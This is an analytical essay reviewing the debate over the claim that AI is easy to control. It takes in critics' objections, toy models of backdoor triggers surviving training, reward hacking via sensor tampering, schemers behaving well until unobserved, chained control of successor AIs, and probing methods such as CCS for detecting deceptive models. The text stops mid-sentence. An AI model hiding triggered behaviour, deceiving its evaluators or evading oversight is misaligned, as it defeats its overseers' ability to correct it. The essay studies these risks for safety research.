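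Belrose imagines an anthropologist studying people 100,000 years ago. The anthropologist could have noted their empathy and their care for children, and correctly predicted that both would last. But the anthropologist would not have said that people were trying to have as many babies as possible, which is roughly what evolution selected for. Belrose's claim is that people hold the values their reward system predictably produces. She uses the example to separate this claim from the popular comparison between AI training and evolution, which she rejects.

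She wrote, "When it comes to AIs, we are the innate reward system", and said we should expect an AI to have the values it appears to have during training. In a later comment under *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (Byrnes, 2023), she explained that by the quoted sentence she meant only that developers update an AI's circuitry directly with white-box optimisers.

The analogy is decent evidence that simple signals can produce durable motives. It is much weaker evidence that developers can choose which motives result. Evolution selected among reward systems over an enormous number of generations, and the anthropologist is predicting the future of motives that have already formed. Belrose's list also includes revenge, which few developers would want to instil.

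How she divides the evidence is another difficulty. Her essay credits the reward system for people's shared motives but blames black-box methods for many people being selfish "when they can get away with it". But every person has had both an upbringing and a reward system. Byrnes, for instance, attributes people growing up kind mostly to innate drives. Behaving worse when nobody is watching is also the human failure closest to scheming, and a reward system with direct access to the brain's connections has not trained it out of people.

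### Pope's comparison of AIs and people

Pope's September essay sorted the ways of controlling someone into three groups and compared how well each works on people and on AIs.

| Method | With people | With AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting: changing what the target perceives | Offers, threats, arguments, emotional appeals | Full control of the input, repeated attempts the AI does not know about, prompts optimised against the model's internals |
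| Training: changing how the target learns | Parenting, schooling and propaganda, which reach only part of a person's experience | Control over all the data, the learning objective and the reward for each action, with tests in millions of situations |
| Cognitive intervention: changing the target's thinking directly | Getting someone drunk to make them more agreeable | Any change to the model's processing that developers can devise |

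He also expected research on controlling AIs to progress faster than research on controlling people. After an experiment, researchers can restore an AI to exactly its earlier state, so one test does not affect the next. A $50 million process for perfectly controlling an AI would work on every copy, while spending that much to perfectly control one person would make little economic sense. AIs also have no legal protection against experiments.

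Much of this advantage comes from AIs being software that people can copy and reset. A customer using a model over the internet can try a thousand prompts on it without access to its weights, but cannot use the model's internals to optimise those prompts.

Pope allowed that people might still be easier to control than AIs, because societies have thousands of years of practice at managing people, but he thought it plausible that the two were already about equally controllable. He saw jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its developers' rules, as evidence that users can also control AIs. He wrote that concluding from jailbreaks that AIs are hard to control is like watching table tennis and deciding that the balls have an intrinsic tendency to reverse direction.

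Control in this sense means control by somebody, who may not be the developer or anyone well-intentioned. Pope drew that conclusion himself. His essay's main point was that governments and rich companies would be able to turn money into "extremely loyal intelligence", and he thought GPT-4 might already be capable enough for a state to use it to read its citizens' messages and look for dissent. This danger becomes more serious as AI becomes easier to control.

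### What "AI is easy to control" added

The November essay made a bolder claim than Belrose had in September. In a passage quoted in the discussion under Byrnes's reply, Belrose and Pope say they will show that "even superhuman AI" will remain much easier to control than people for the foreseeable future. They also argue that even if future AIs think too fast for people to supervise them directly, it will still be easy to give them human values. *Some quick thoughts on AI is easy to control*, a reply by the author of a website that calls for an AI moratorium, quotes this argument and many of the essay's other main passages.

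The explanation of what happens to a secret murder plot also changed. In September, Belrose argued that the plot would disappear because it did not help the AI earn good ratings. The November essay adds that its circuitry "can be dismantled and reconfigured into circuits that directly improve performance". This is a better argument because it explains how removing the plot could improve performance, by freeing its circuitry for something more useful. It holds only if the network has a use for those parts and can get from the old circuit to the new one in small steps that improve the score along the way.

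Two of the essay's other advantages match groups in Pope's table. Belrose and Pope say that developers have full control over an AI's "sensory environment" because they supply all of its text and images. Developers can also intervene in the AI's cognition and test the result. Byrnes quotes Belrose and Pope's description of how this is done. Researchers run the AI in a variety of simulated environments, with and without the intervention, and reset its memories each time so that it cannot adapt, which is not possible in psychology experiments.

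Cognitive intervention is the part of the essay closest to the tools that Belrose's team had built. LEACE and steering vectors are both examples of such interventions. But the description Byrnes quotes is about how to test interventions in general and names no particular method. It shows that LEACE would fit into the plan, not that the team built LEACE for it, and the LEACE paper gave other reasons for building it.

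The essay's largest addition to the September argument is the claim that values are easy to learn. Belrose and Pope infer that values can't be very complex, because almost everyone in a society understands its values and children pick them up within a few years. Science and technology can grow too complicated for any one person to learn because people divide the work, but everyone has to learn their society's values. They add that language models can already judge the morality of complex actions that a superintelligence might take.

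In a comment under *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (Soares, 2023), Pope explained that this argument concerns the order in which an AI learns things. He wrote that human values are easy for a network to learn and to connect to its decisions, so as AIs become more capable, developers should reach one that is aligned before one that could destroy civilisation by itself. *AI is easy to control* then argues that an AI that learns morality first will want to help people keep it moral as it grows more powerful.

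The image-classifier experiments that Belrose, Pope and colleagues published in 2024 bear on this, though only by analogy. The classifiers learned simple pixel statistics first, but relied on them less when better guides to the right answer became available. Values might last longer if trainers kept rewarding them, but then the continued reward would preserve them, and learning them first would do little to guarantee that they stay.

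To extend the argument to very capable systems, Belrose and Pope rely on each generation of controllable AIs helping people to control the next. They wrote that this process could apparently "continue indefinitely", but a long series of steps would require each one to be very reliable. If each step independently succeeded 99% of the time, twenty in a row would succeed about 82% of the time. Keeping the total risk over ten steps to 1% would allow each a failure rate of only about 0.1%. The risks may not be independent, and AIs might get better at controlling their successors, but the process needs some such improvement to continue for long.

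Belrose later said that the essay's 1% estimate of extinction risk excludes deliberate misuse. Even Zvi Mowshowitz, who thought the core arguments badly wrong, agreed in *AI #41* that a 1% risk would be acceptable given the alternatives, if the number were accurate. The essay ends by predicting that future AIs will show emotions and desires that deserve serious ethical consideration. This is in tension with the case for control, because part of the advantage in Pope's table comes from AIs having no rights, and giving them such consideration might mean losing some of that advantage.

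### Two meanings of "white box"

Belrose and Pope used "white box" to mean only full access to a system, but many readers took it to mean that engineers understand how the system works. Byrnes had argued with Belrose about the words a couple of months before writing his reply. In the reply, he proposed that everyone stop using them and instead offered two facts that he hoped both sides could accept.

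One is that a language model's behaviour is very hard to explain. If a model reliably answers "apple" rather than "banana" to some prompt, finding a satisfying, intuitive reason might take decades. The designers of an aeroplane that pitches left at low air pressure could probably explain why quite quickly. The other is that anyone training a language model can view all its weights and activations and run gradient descent on them. Nobody can do that even to a mouse's brain. According to Mowshowitz, Andrew Critch, who also writes about AI risk, preferred to keep the term and bring its use in line with other fields.

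The misunderstanding affected the debate. Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had only skimmed the essay. He responded to its white-box section that there is "a huge gap" between having the weights and understanding what is going on inside, and that interpretability research was too slow to close it. Pope replied that Soares had missed the point, which had "~nothing to do with mech interp" (mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the algorithms inside a network). Pope said the point was only that white-box optimisation is better than black-box optimisation at controlling things, and that this holds "even if the person using the optimizers has no idea" how the system works inside.

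Pope said he had not consulted Belrose, but she took much the same position under Byrnes's reply. She denied that the arguments depend on future AI resembling a language model. She wrote that they apply as long as developers align AIs with some kind of white-box optimisation instead of relying on prompts or "carrot-and-stick incentives".

Pope's statement describes training well. It fits cognitive interventions less well, because someone has to decide which activations to change. LEACE falls in between, because its user needs activations and examples labelled with the concept to be erased, but does not have to know how the network computes or uses that concept. The tuned lens does not change the model. Developers who accepted the white-box argument would not need a lens to train a model, though they might still want one to check what the training had produced.

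### A model with a trigger

The claim that training removes secret plans is the weakest step in the argument, and a model with only two weights is enough to show why:

output = w₁x + w₂t(x)

Here x is the ordinary input, and t(x) is a trigger that equals 1 when a rare signal is present and 0 otherwise. Suppose the right answer is always 2x, and the model starts with w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 5. It answers correctly unless the signal appears, and then it is wrong by 5. With squared error as the loss, the gradients are

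gradient for w₁ = 2 × error × x
gradient for w₂ = 2 × error × t(x)

If the signal never appears in the training data, t(x) is always 0, so the gradient for w₂ is also 0 and w₂ stays at 5 however long training runs. That gradient is correct, because changing w₂ would not affect the training score, so gradient descent has not been tricked. Belrose is right that the calculation covers everything inside the network, but the hidden behaviour survives anyway. Adding that a plot is useless for earning good ratings doesn't help her argument, because a part that neither helps nor hurts has a gradient of zero.

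Something has to penalise the hidden behaviour, and one candidate is weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Useful weights recover because their gradients push them back up, while w₂ keeps shrinking. If decay removes a thousandth of the weight per step, 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, of w₂ remains after 1,000 steps, and less than 1% after 5,000. But decay in large models is often much weaker. The widely used optimiser AdamW multiplies the decay setting by the learning rate. With typical language-model values of 0.1 and 0.0001, each step removes only a hundred-thousandth of the weight, and 99% of w₂ remains after 1,000 steps.

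Training works much faster if the signal appears in the data. Suppose the other examples hold w₁ at 2. The error on a triggered example is then w₂, the gradient is 2w₂, and a step size of 0.01 removes 2% of the weight. Fifty triggered examples leave 36% of w₂, about as much as 1,000 steps of the stronger decay. Two hundred examples leave less than 2%. Developers can therefore search for inputs that set off bad behaviour and train on them, but they have to find the trigger or something close to it. Human ratings have the same limit, since people can only rate answers that the model has given.

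Real networks differ from this model in ways that matter for Belrose's claim. The biggest is that they use the same weights for many jobs. Suppose the trigger's effect also passes through w₁:

output = w₁x + w₁w₂t(x)

If ordinary training now moves w₁ from 2 to 1, the effect of the trigger halves, even though w₂ still has a gradient of zero. Networks often lose old abilities when developers train them on something new, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A commenter under Soares's post offered this as evidence that gradient descent quickly puts every part of a network to use for the current task. It is probably the best support for the November essay's view that training dismantles a plot and reuses its parts. But if the task had required a larger w₁, the trigger's effect would have grown. Training will disturb hidden behaviour that shares weights with the task, but it may not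 remove it. Researchers later measured this in language models with planted triggers.

A real trigger might also never be exactly zero on ordinary inputs. If t(x) were 0.01 on those inputs, the error would be 0.01w₂ and the gradient 0.0002w₂. At the same step size, training would remove two millionths of w₂ per step. After 1,000 steps 99.8% would remain, and after a million about 14%. The gradient is proportional to the square of t(x), so training reduces w₂ very slowly when t(x) is close to zero.

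The zero gradient also supports Belrose's argument. The example assumes that w₂ starts at 5. If it started at 0, training would leave it at 0, because the gradient is zero when the data never sets off the trigger. A hidden aim would have to come from something that training did reward, such as general skill at planning, or from an earlier stage of training on different data.

The two-weight model is closer to a planted backdoor than to a schemer, though. The weight w₂ does nothing during training, whereas the circuitry behind a schemer's aim would generally have a gradient, and training could strengthen it as long as it kept producing good answers. The reply *Some quick thoughts on AI is easy to control* objects that gradient descent would make such an agent better at scoring well but would not push it to change its aim.

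## The first objections and the authors' replies, 2023 and 2024

"AI is easy to control" drew detailed criticism within days. Few critics denied that developers can do things to a network that nobody can do to a person. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, accepted the main advantages that Belrose and Pope listed, and thought AI should have little difficulty imitating human value judgements. Critics disputed how much control these advantages provide.

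### Understanding may help capabilities first

Soares objected that having an AI's weights is far from understanding them, but as Pope told him, this missed the argument about training. His second point about understanding is harder to dismiss. He thought researchers probably could work out what goes on inside an AI, and that this would eventually teach them how to align it, but he expected them to learn how to make it more capable first. For example, they might notice that parts of a network duplicate each other's work and switch to a better design. To get as far as alignment, people would have to stop building stronger systems just as it became cheaper to build them.

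Pope's reply did not address Soares's objection that understanding a model could help researchers build a better one. The problem does not affect gradient descent, but it does affect the cognitive interventions in the November essay, which work better the more researchers know about a model. Belrose's tools are mild evidence against Soares, since researchers get few ideas for a better network from a lens or a concept eraser, though they might get many from a full account of how a model reasons.

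Soares also doubted that people's first theory of how AIs think would still hold for a superintelligence. He gave Newtonian mechanics as an example of a theory that failed under new conditions. At 1% of the speed of light, Newton's formula for kinetic energy is off by less than 0.01%, but at 90% the true energy is 3.2 times what the formula gives. Physicists could see the failure and look for a better theory, whereas Soares thought people would get no second attempt with an AI that could overpower them. He didn't expect simulations to help much, because a capable AI could tell a simulated opportunity from a real one.

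The physics example also shows why the speed of AI progress matters. At 30% of the speed of light, Newton's formula is only about 7% too low, so someone who kept measuring would notice the error while it was still small. Belrose expected no sudden jumps in capabilities, in which case developers might get similar warnings. But they would get none if the important change were a threshold, such as the point at which an AI can get away with disobedience, because a competent schemer would behave well until then.

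### What evolution can show

Soares compared arguing for current training methods to training squirrels to reproduce and being reassured that they haven't invented birth control. Squirrels aren't clever enough to invent it, so their failure to do so is almost no evidence of what smarter squirrels would do. Humans invented birth control even though evolution had selected them for leaving descendants too.

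Pope replied that evolution and machine learning are different processes, and that this explains their different outcomes. He wrote that using one to predict the other was only slightly less absurd than drawing conclusions about cheesy humour from dairy products. The main difference is that gradient descent directly changes the weights that produce the behaviour, while evolution selects genomes, which build a brain that then learns its own motives from experience. Evolution can't correct a motive in that brain, even if it leads to fewer children. Marks agreed that evolution is misleading about many aspects of alignment, partly because gradient descent makes it harder for a model to preserve thinking that earns no reward.

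Mikhail Samin, who runs a website calling for an AI moratorium, objected that evolution also had white-box access to human design. Evolution changed the design directly, but it never computed which change would help, so it was not a white-box optimiser in Belrose and Pope's sense.

Soares's argument doesn't depend on birth control, which Pope rightly considers poor evidence about neural networks. The two-weight model with a trigger showed that training may leave behaviour unchanged in situations that never arise in the training data, and a real chance to seize power is probably one of them. How a network behaves in those situations depends on its inductive bias. We can't determine that bias from the squirrel example or from the fact that evolution is a bad analogy.

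### Knowing what people want

Soares had a similar complaint about the claim that values are easy to learn. He wrote that nobody disputed that a capable AI could work out what people want, and that the hard part was getting it to care. To show how an AI could understand what people want without caring about it, he imagined training one to think like the mathematician John von Neumann. The AI might copy von Neumann's thinking so well that it reasoned, as he would have in its place, that it was not human and should find out what it really wanted before helping anyone.

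Pope answered that the essay claimed values would guide an AI's decisions, not just that the AI would know them. This is a stronger claim than the one Soares attacked, but as a commenter under Soares's post pointed out, the essay had supported it with examples of AI making moral judgements, and those examples show only that the AI knows the values.

Another commenter offered better evidence, which is that GPT-4 acts on what the user wants as well as understanding it. Someone in need who is helped by a stranger can reasonably conclude that the stranger cares a little. The commenter admitted that this was not extremely strong evidence, since a model might help only because it was in training. The behavior does count against the possibility that the model understands requests but has no tendency to act on them, but it can't rule out a schemer, which would also help.

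### Simple drives and secret desires

Instead of calling language models "black box" or "white box", Byrnes had said that they are hard to explain but easy to inspect and modify. He thought neither fact was enough by itself to make anyone optimistic or pessimistic. Kaj Sotala questioned the first in the comments, saying it might take less than a decade to develop a rigorous theory and tools for explaining a model's answers.

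Byrnes's more substantial objection was to the comparison with people. He thought crediting parents with their children's kindness was almost as absurd as crediting them with their children's four-chambered hearts, because evolution was mostly responsible for both. He guessed that the drives behind compassion would amount to hundreds of lines of code, but nobody knew what those lines were, so he did not see why their simplicity should reassure anyone. Human feedback does not recover them either, because it trains a model on the preferences of adults, and an adult's sense of humour is very different from the innate drive that makes a baby laugh.

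Sotala suggested that Belrose and Pope might have meant that researchers who can experiment on an AI's internals would find a simple drive more easily than a complicated one. That is true, but simple things can still be hard to find. There are about 10³⁰ possible programs only 100 bits long, far too many to try one by one. Belrose's case is stronger if a large share of simple reward systems would produce decent values, because developers would then need to find only one of them. The human reward system works fairly well, but a single example is little evidence of how common such systems are.

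Byrnes also pointed out that a person can harbour a secret desire for years without acting on it, and the brain does not necessarily overwrite it. If an AI learned as a brain does, it might keep a secret plan in the same way. His guess was that brains edit desires mainly by temporal-difference learning, a cruder method than gradient descent. It adjusts an estimate V of future reward by

change in V = α × (reward received + next estimate − V)

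where α sets the size of the step. Someone who expects great happiness from leaving their job, but never leaves, gets no outcome to compare with that estimate. The estimate can survive for years.

Belrose asked why anyone should expect the human reward system to overwrite all secret desires, and how Byrnes knew that it wasn't doing so. The first question is fair, but it weakens her analogy. She had used the reward system to show that crude, direct changes to a brain produce reliable motives. If the reward system leaves secret desires in place, it doesn't support the further claim that training removes secret plans. Byrnes's explanation gives little reason to worry about a language model trained end to end by gradient descent. His objection applies mostly to the kind of AI he expected people to build instead.

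### AI that keeps learning

Byrnes was thinking of what he called "brain-like AGI", which would learn by reinforcement and keep changing its weights as it worked. When a person thinks about a hard scientific question for ten minutes, changes in the brain during the first five minutes help with the next five. The language models of 2023 did not change their weights while answering. Byrnes asked Belrose and Pope to say clearly that they would disavow the essay if the most powerful future AI worked differently from such models. They could still think that AI of another kind would be easy to control, but he wanted them to acknowledge that this would need a new argument. He wrote that people were already building other kinds of AI and taking the essay as confirmation that those were safe too.

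Belrose thought no new argument was needed as long as developers used white-box optimisation to align the AI. They then argued about two of the other advantages the essay described.

The first advantage developers have over parents was control over everything an AI perceives. Byrnes replied that he could work out something important about string theory while lying in bed and staring into space, and that control over an AI's inputs would matter less if it could do the same. Belrose thought it would still matter a lot. Developers can also stop an AI's reasoning whenever they like, make it explain itself in ordinary language, or return it to an earlier state. Parents can do nothing comparable, but developers have to know when to use these powers, and a scheming AI's explanation may be false.

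The second was repeatable experiments. Byrnes wrote that once an AI that keeps learning has read the morning newspaper, it is no longer the AI that the developers tested, so their results are at least open to question. Belrose replied that developers could include the learning in the tests by letting the AI learn in different environments and watching what happens. She added that unstable learning would harm capabilities as well as alignment, so critics needed a reason to think it would harm alignment more, and in ways that developers would miss. Sotala also thought Byrnes was exaggerating, since someone who had studied Sotala closely for a year would still understand him well after he read a newspaper.

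Byrnes replied that the better comparison was with how a person changes over years. He expected companies to want AIs that could learn any job, like a startup founder who has to master dozens of things. Nobody could test in advance for every combination of skills such an AI might pick up.

Belrose's proposal would help, but only for the period the tests cover. If developers let 1,000 copies of an AI learn for a month in varied conditions and none went wrong, they could be 95% confident, by a standard statistical rule, that the monthly risk was at most about 0.3%. A risk that stays at 0.3% a month adds up to about 7% over two years, and if the risk grows as the AI learns, a one-month test gives no upper bound on the later risk.

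### Rewards for looking good

Marks raised a problem that also applies to language models. People reward answers that look good to them, which are not always the ones they would want if they knew more. An AI trained on such rewards might learn to deceive people by inserting subtle errors or tampering with the sensors they rely on. It might also learn to seek a thumbs-up rather than to help the person giving it.

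A small model shows how white-box optimisation handles this. Let h be 1 if the person is happy and 0 otherwise, and let b be 1 if someone presses the button and 0 otherwise. The AI estimates how good an outcome is by

estimate = w₁h + w₂b

and training fits the estimate to the reward, which is 1 whenever someone presses the button. In the early data, h and b are always equal. If both weights start at 0, they have identical gradients and both rise to 0.5. The AI now values happiness and the button equally, and nothing in the data tells it which one its developers meant.

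Then the AI fools someone into pressing the button when they should be unhappy, so h is 0 and b is 1. The estimate is 0.5 and the reward is 1. With squared error, the gradient is −1 for w₂ and 0 for w₁, so a step size of 0.1 raises w₂ to 0.6. If training continues on both kinds of example, w₂ approaches 1 and w₁ approaches 0. The optimiser has then efficiently trained the AI to care only about the button. If the developers had noticed the deception and changed that reward to 0, the same procedure would have trained it to care only about happiness.

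Marks pointed out that inductive bias does not solve the problem when the reward itself favours looking good over being good. Developers could stop training before the AI learned to deceive, but he wanted a stronger argument that it would be reliably aligned by then. He also worried that the problem could appear suddenly as models grew, because training can only reward tricking an overseer once the model is capable enough to do it well.

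Marks was also puzzled by the essay's treatment of jailbreaks as a way to control AI. A developer who wants a model never to produce racist text has failed if a user can get it to do so with a little pressure, even though the user has succeeded. One commenter defended the essay by arguing that people are still in control because a person has to carry out the jailbreak. That addresses a worry about AI acting on its own, but the developer has still failed to prevent the racist text.

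### Whether training needs a safe target

Samin's central objection was that nobody knows how to specify a goal that would be safe for a superintelligence to pursue. He guessed that human values could be described in less than a gigabyte, but thought them too complex to write down as a target. Even with a safe target, he argued, training could produce an AI that pursued something else that had only correlated with that target during training. He thought it was easier to instill human values in children because they are born wanting many of the things adults want. An alien child that loved sorting pebbles could learn a human language through rewards, but it would probably still love sorting pebbles.

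Belrose rejected the idea that an AI should pursue a target at all. She explained why in a January 2024 online argument with Jessica Taylor and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two writers on AI risk. Mowshowitz quoted and analysed the argument in *AI #48* (2024). "Inner alignment" usually means that a model has adopted the goal its training rewards. Belrose said "we never want inner alignment", because rewards are always imperfect stand-ins for what people want and an AI that pursued them would exploit their flaws. She wanted rewards to shape the model's behaviour without becoming something it tries to obtain. She thought friendly dispositions were easy to learn and that many imperfect training methods would produce them.

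When Yudkowsky asked for the method, she pointed to a public software library and recommended its tool for direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO uses pairs of answers, A and B, that people have compared. Let m measure how much training has shifted the model from B towards A:

m = log(new odds of A against B ÷ old odds of A against B)

For a pair in which someone preferred A, the loss is −log σ(βm), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and the developer chooses β. The calculation only makes preferred answers more likely. It does not require the model to represent or pursue a reward, so it fits Belrose's description well.

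Mistakes by the people comparing answers still affect training, which can magnify them. If people prefer A in 55% of comparisons, the average loss is lowest when σ(βm) = 0.55, which makes βm about 0.2. With a typical β of 0.1, m is 2, and the odds of A rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. A model that originally gave each answer half the time would now give A 88% of the time. If A is a subtly wrong answer that fools people slightly more often than not, training has given the model a bad disposition.

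Mowshowitz agreed with Belrose that an AI running on habits that people like would be less likely to plan ways of manipulating its evaluators or hacking the server. But he expected training to tune those habits until they exploited the evaluators' mistakes, even without planning. He also thought an AI relies on habits while its abilities are limited. He expected more capable AIs to switch to deliberate planning, much as top athletes sometimes have to relearn basic skills from first principles because their old habits won't take them any further.

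Belrose repeatedly argued that if a behaviour does not help a model predict text, and the model could use those parameters for something else, training would prevent or remove it. She used this to predict that no amount of training on text would turn a model into a coherent agent. Mowshowitz replied that people plan and pursue goals, so a model that predicts what they write has to be able to model planning, and it or its user could then apply that ability elsewhere. Taylor made a similar argument, and Belrose agreed that a system that predicts people well enough would behave like them in some situations. This is a substantial concession because the ability to simulate a schemer, though not the same as a hidden plan, is useful for prediction, so her argument gives no reason to expect training to remove it.

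Yudkowsky objected that brains are under pressure to save energy by firing fewer neurons, yet this never removed the many human desires that have nothing to do with spreading genes. A neural network performs the same multiplications at each step whether or not they are useful, so there is even less pressure on it to lose unnecessary goals. This answers the claim that training would remove a plot to save computation, but Belrose and Pope had argued that training would reuse the plot's circuitry for something better, a process that does not depend on saving energy.

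Mowshowitz decided these exchanges were not making progress and planned to write less about them. In the comments under *AI #41*, he said he had already spent hours on an earlier exchange with Pope. Another commenter thought Pope's opponents had made even less effort, since Soares had only skimmed the essay and Yudkowsky had answered with a few tweets. Belrose offered to have a dialogue with Soares and said more direct criticisms of the pessimists' arguments were coming.

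### Aligning the next generation

Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, thought Belrose and Pope's plan for each generation of AIs to help control the next would work only with a strong kind of control. Suppose that whenever generation n is aligned, people and those AIs together can make generation n + 1 aligned:

generation n aligned → generation n + 1 aligned

If the first generation is aligned, every later one is too. But suppose they can only monitor and restrict the next generation well enough to get useful work out of it without a catastrophe:

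generation n aligned → generation n + 1 safe to use

Generation n + 1 might then be a schemer that behaves because it would otherwise be caught. People could not trust it to align generation n + 2, so the chain stops. In Greenblatt's example, every AI smarter than a person is a schemer that turns on people once its tasks become extremely hard for them to oversee. Careful supervision could keep the first such AIs in check, but not an endless series of successors.

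Greenblatt still thought the weaker kind of control was very useful. AIs at roughly human level could speed up safety research, because developers can run many copies cheaply and fast. But the speedup might not be enough. He imagined that making the next step safe could take the 300 best safety researchers 500 years. To finish in two years, AIs would have to do as much work as 75,000 such researchers, in a field where it is hard to tell good work from bad. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, objected that AIs would also speed up the development of dangerous systems. Greenblatt answered that safety research could still succeed if finding a method that worked at every level took less effort than building an uncontrollable AI.

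Marks said this was probably his biggest disagreement with Belrose and Pope, and asked for an argument beyond the general hope that repeated attempts would work. Belrose's long reply under the same post did not address it. White-box optimisation helps at every step, but another AI still has to judge whether the new AI is aligned, and it may be less capable than the one it is judging. Without an answer, the essay's claim about superhuman AI has much less support than its claim about existing models.

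### When people don't use the solution

Byrnes thought an AI takeover would be likely even if there were an easy way to control AI, because some people would not use it. Someone who badly wants to win a war or make money might build an AI that pursues the same goal just as hard. Others might think it unethical to make AIs with no aspirations of their own, or trust safeguards that do not work. A few would build uncontrolled AIs just to see what happened. Humanity's survival would then depend on the ability of controlled AIs to defend against uncontrolled ones, and he leaned towards pessimism about that.

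Belrose considered this objection outside the scope of her response, because the 1% estimate left out misuse. Byrnes did not think "misuse" was the right word for someone building a dangerous AI by accident. Belrose also argued that decent people have kept dangerous people more or less under control for millennia, and that good AIs could probably do the same with rogue AIs. She thought the evidence on whether attack or defence would have the advantage was mixed but weakly favoured defence.

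In a comment quoted in *AI #41*, she said there would always be misaligned AIs, just as there are "misaligned" humans, and that a serious attempt to prevent them would increase the risk of tyranny. Mowshowitz did not see how anyone could be 99% sure of surviving in such a world. He argued that people who handed more power to their AIs would outcompete those who didn't, and that the AIs best at gaining resources would spread. Human history is limited evidence because dangerous people and those who restrained them had roughly similar abilities.

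Critch's estimates show that a person could accept every technical claim in the essay and still reject its 1% estimate. Critch largely endorsed Belrose and Pope's claims about control and put the chance of losing control of the first advanced AI at only 10%, but put the chance of doom at 85%. Even if every loss of control ended in doom, these figures imply an 83% chance of doom when control succeeds.

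### Different facts and different kinds of AI

Seth Herd, another commenter, rightly attributed much of the disagreement to people having different kinds of AI in mind without saying so. Marks was very optimistic about staying safe with language models not much smarter than the smartest people, but he worried about much smarter systems that pass lab tests and then act in the world, where they are hard to monitor. Byrnes said that if future AI resembled the language models of 2023, many of the essay's optimistic claims seemed plausible to him, but so did many pessimistic claims.

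Greenblatt and the optimists also disagree when they are discussing the same kind of AI. He put the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI at around 15% on the default path, even for systems with exactly human abilities, because companies would run so many of them so fast. They disagree about facts, including how often training produces schemers and how well people would supervise them, and experiments on existing models can provide evidence about these questions.

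Such experiments provide less evidence about an AI that learns in a different way. Byrnes often worried that someone would decide language models were low-risk, make one more powerful by adding open-ended reinforcement learning in the real world, and never check whether the original reasons for thinking it safe still applied. Belrose's argument about white-box optimisation might apply to the new system too, but its developers would need new evidence about what that optimisation had produced.

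## Probing for what a model knows but does not say, 2022 to 2025

Training a model does not show its developers whether it is scheming, so they need evidence from its internals. Belrose's team mostly worked on the narrower question of whether a model's activations contain the right answer when its output is wrong. A probe that found the right answer there could expose a false output that people could not otherwise check.

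### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for Christiano's research organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates the problem with an imagined AI that guards a diamond. The AI predicts what a security camera will show after each possible series of actions, and the system carries out the series whose predicted video looks best to people. But a thief could take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the video looks the same as if the diamond were safe. To predict that video, the AI must have worked out that the thief would tamper with the camera. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means getting the AI to report the tampering.

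An obvious approach is to add a reporter, a part of the network that reads the activations and answers questions, and to train it on cases simple enough for people to know the answers. But this training could produce either of two very different reporters. A "direct translator" puts what the AI has worked out into human terms, while a "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. Both answer every training question correctly, so the training loss does not favour the translator. They give different answers only when the video fools people, which is when people most need the truth. If the people labelling the training cases make mistakes, the simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces those mistakes.

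EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* says the lab works on this problem because people lack "surefire ways to understand the beliefs of models and systems that we train". When a system knows something people don't, they can't be sure of getting it out. Asking the model is risky because even ordinary training rewards likely text, and people often write false things. A later EleutherAI write-up was more explicit about the danger, saying a solution would let people "detect deceptive models before they get out of hand".

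### Searching for truth without labels

EleutherAI built on contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for finding truth in a model's activations without giving the probe any correct answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) introduced CCS, which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

The researchers took yes-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and ran the model on each question twice, once with "Yes" added and once with "No". They subtracted the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and did the same for "No", so that the probe could not simply detect the last word. The probe then gave each version a probability of being true, p₊ for "Yes" and p₋ for "No". Training minimised

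loss = (p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term pushes one of them towards zero, since a probe could otherwise make the first term zero by always outputting 0.5.

Suppose the probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2. The first term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.2² = 0.04, for a loss of 0.05. A probe that gave 0.5 to both would have a loss of 0.25. Swapping the probabilities, so that "Yes" gets 0.2 and "No" gets 0.9, also gives 0.05, because the loss depends on whether the two answers are scored as opposites and not on which one is true. Burns and colleagues therefore scored their probes by whichever reading was more accurate, the one where a high probability means "true" or the one where it means "false".

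Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, after a correction for favouring one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. The team also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This worked only on UnifiedQA, whose accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The result gave some support to the idea that a model's activations can hold an answer that its output does not give, though it came from a single model.

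The weakness of CCS is that many things besides truth come in opposites. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that for any way of dividing questions into two groups, some probe achieves a loss of zero by indicating the group. In one of their experiments, they asked whether film reviews were positive or negative and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. A probe could give the "positive" version 1 and the "negative" version 0 when the word is "Banana", and the reverse when it is "Shed". Its two probabilities would add up to 1 and show complete confidence, so both terms of the loss would be zero even though the probe ignored the review.

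A linear probe could compute this only if the activations contained a direction that is high for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and low for the other two combinations. The proof does not show that such a direction exists, but the activations of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, did contain one. Many of the CCS probes learned to identify the random word perfectly, and accuracy on the reviews fell to chance.

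The researchers then replaced the random word with the opinion of a character, Alice, and CCS learned to predict her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a subtler version, the prompt described Alice's general views in the same words every time. Almost half the probes, which differed only in their random starting values, still learned Alice's answers on the texts those views affected. This is very close to the human simulator ARC had worried about. A language model has to represent what many people would say, and each of those people is roughly consistent too.

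### VINC

In spring 2023 a team at EleutherAI and elsewhere tried to make CCS more reliable, because its results varied a lot between runs, datasets and models. Their method, VINC, is named after the properties it looks for: variance, invariance and negative covariance. It builds on a simpler method from Burns and colleagues, which subtracts the activations of each "No" version from those of its "Yes" version and finds the direction in which these differences vary most.

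The team showed why this simpler method might find truth. If A and B are the scores of the two versions along some direction, then

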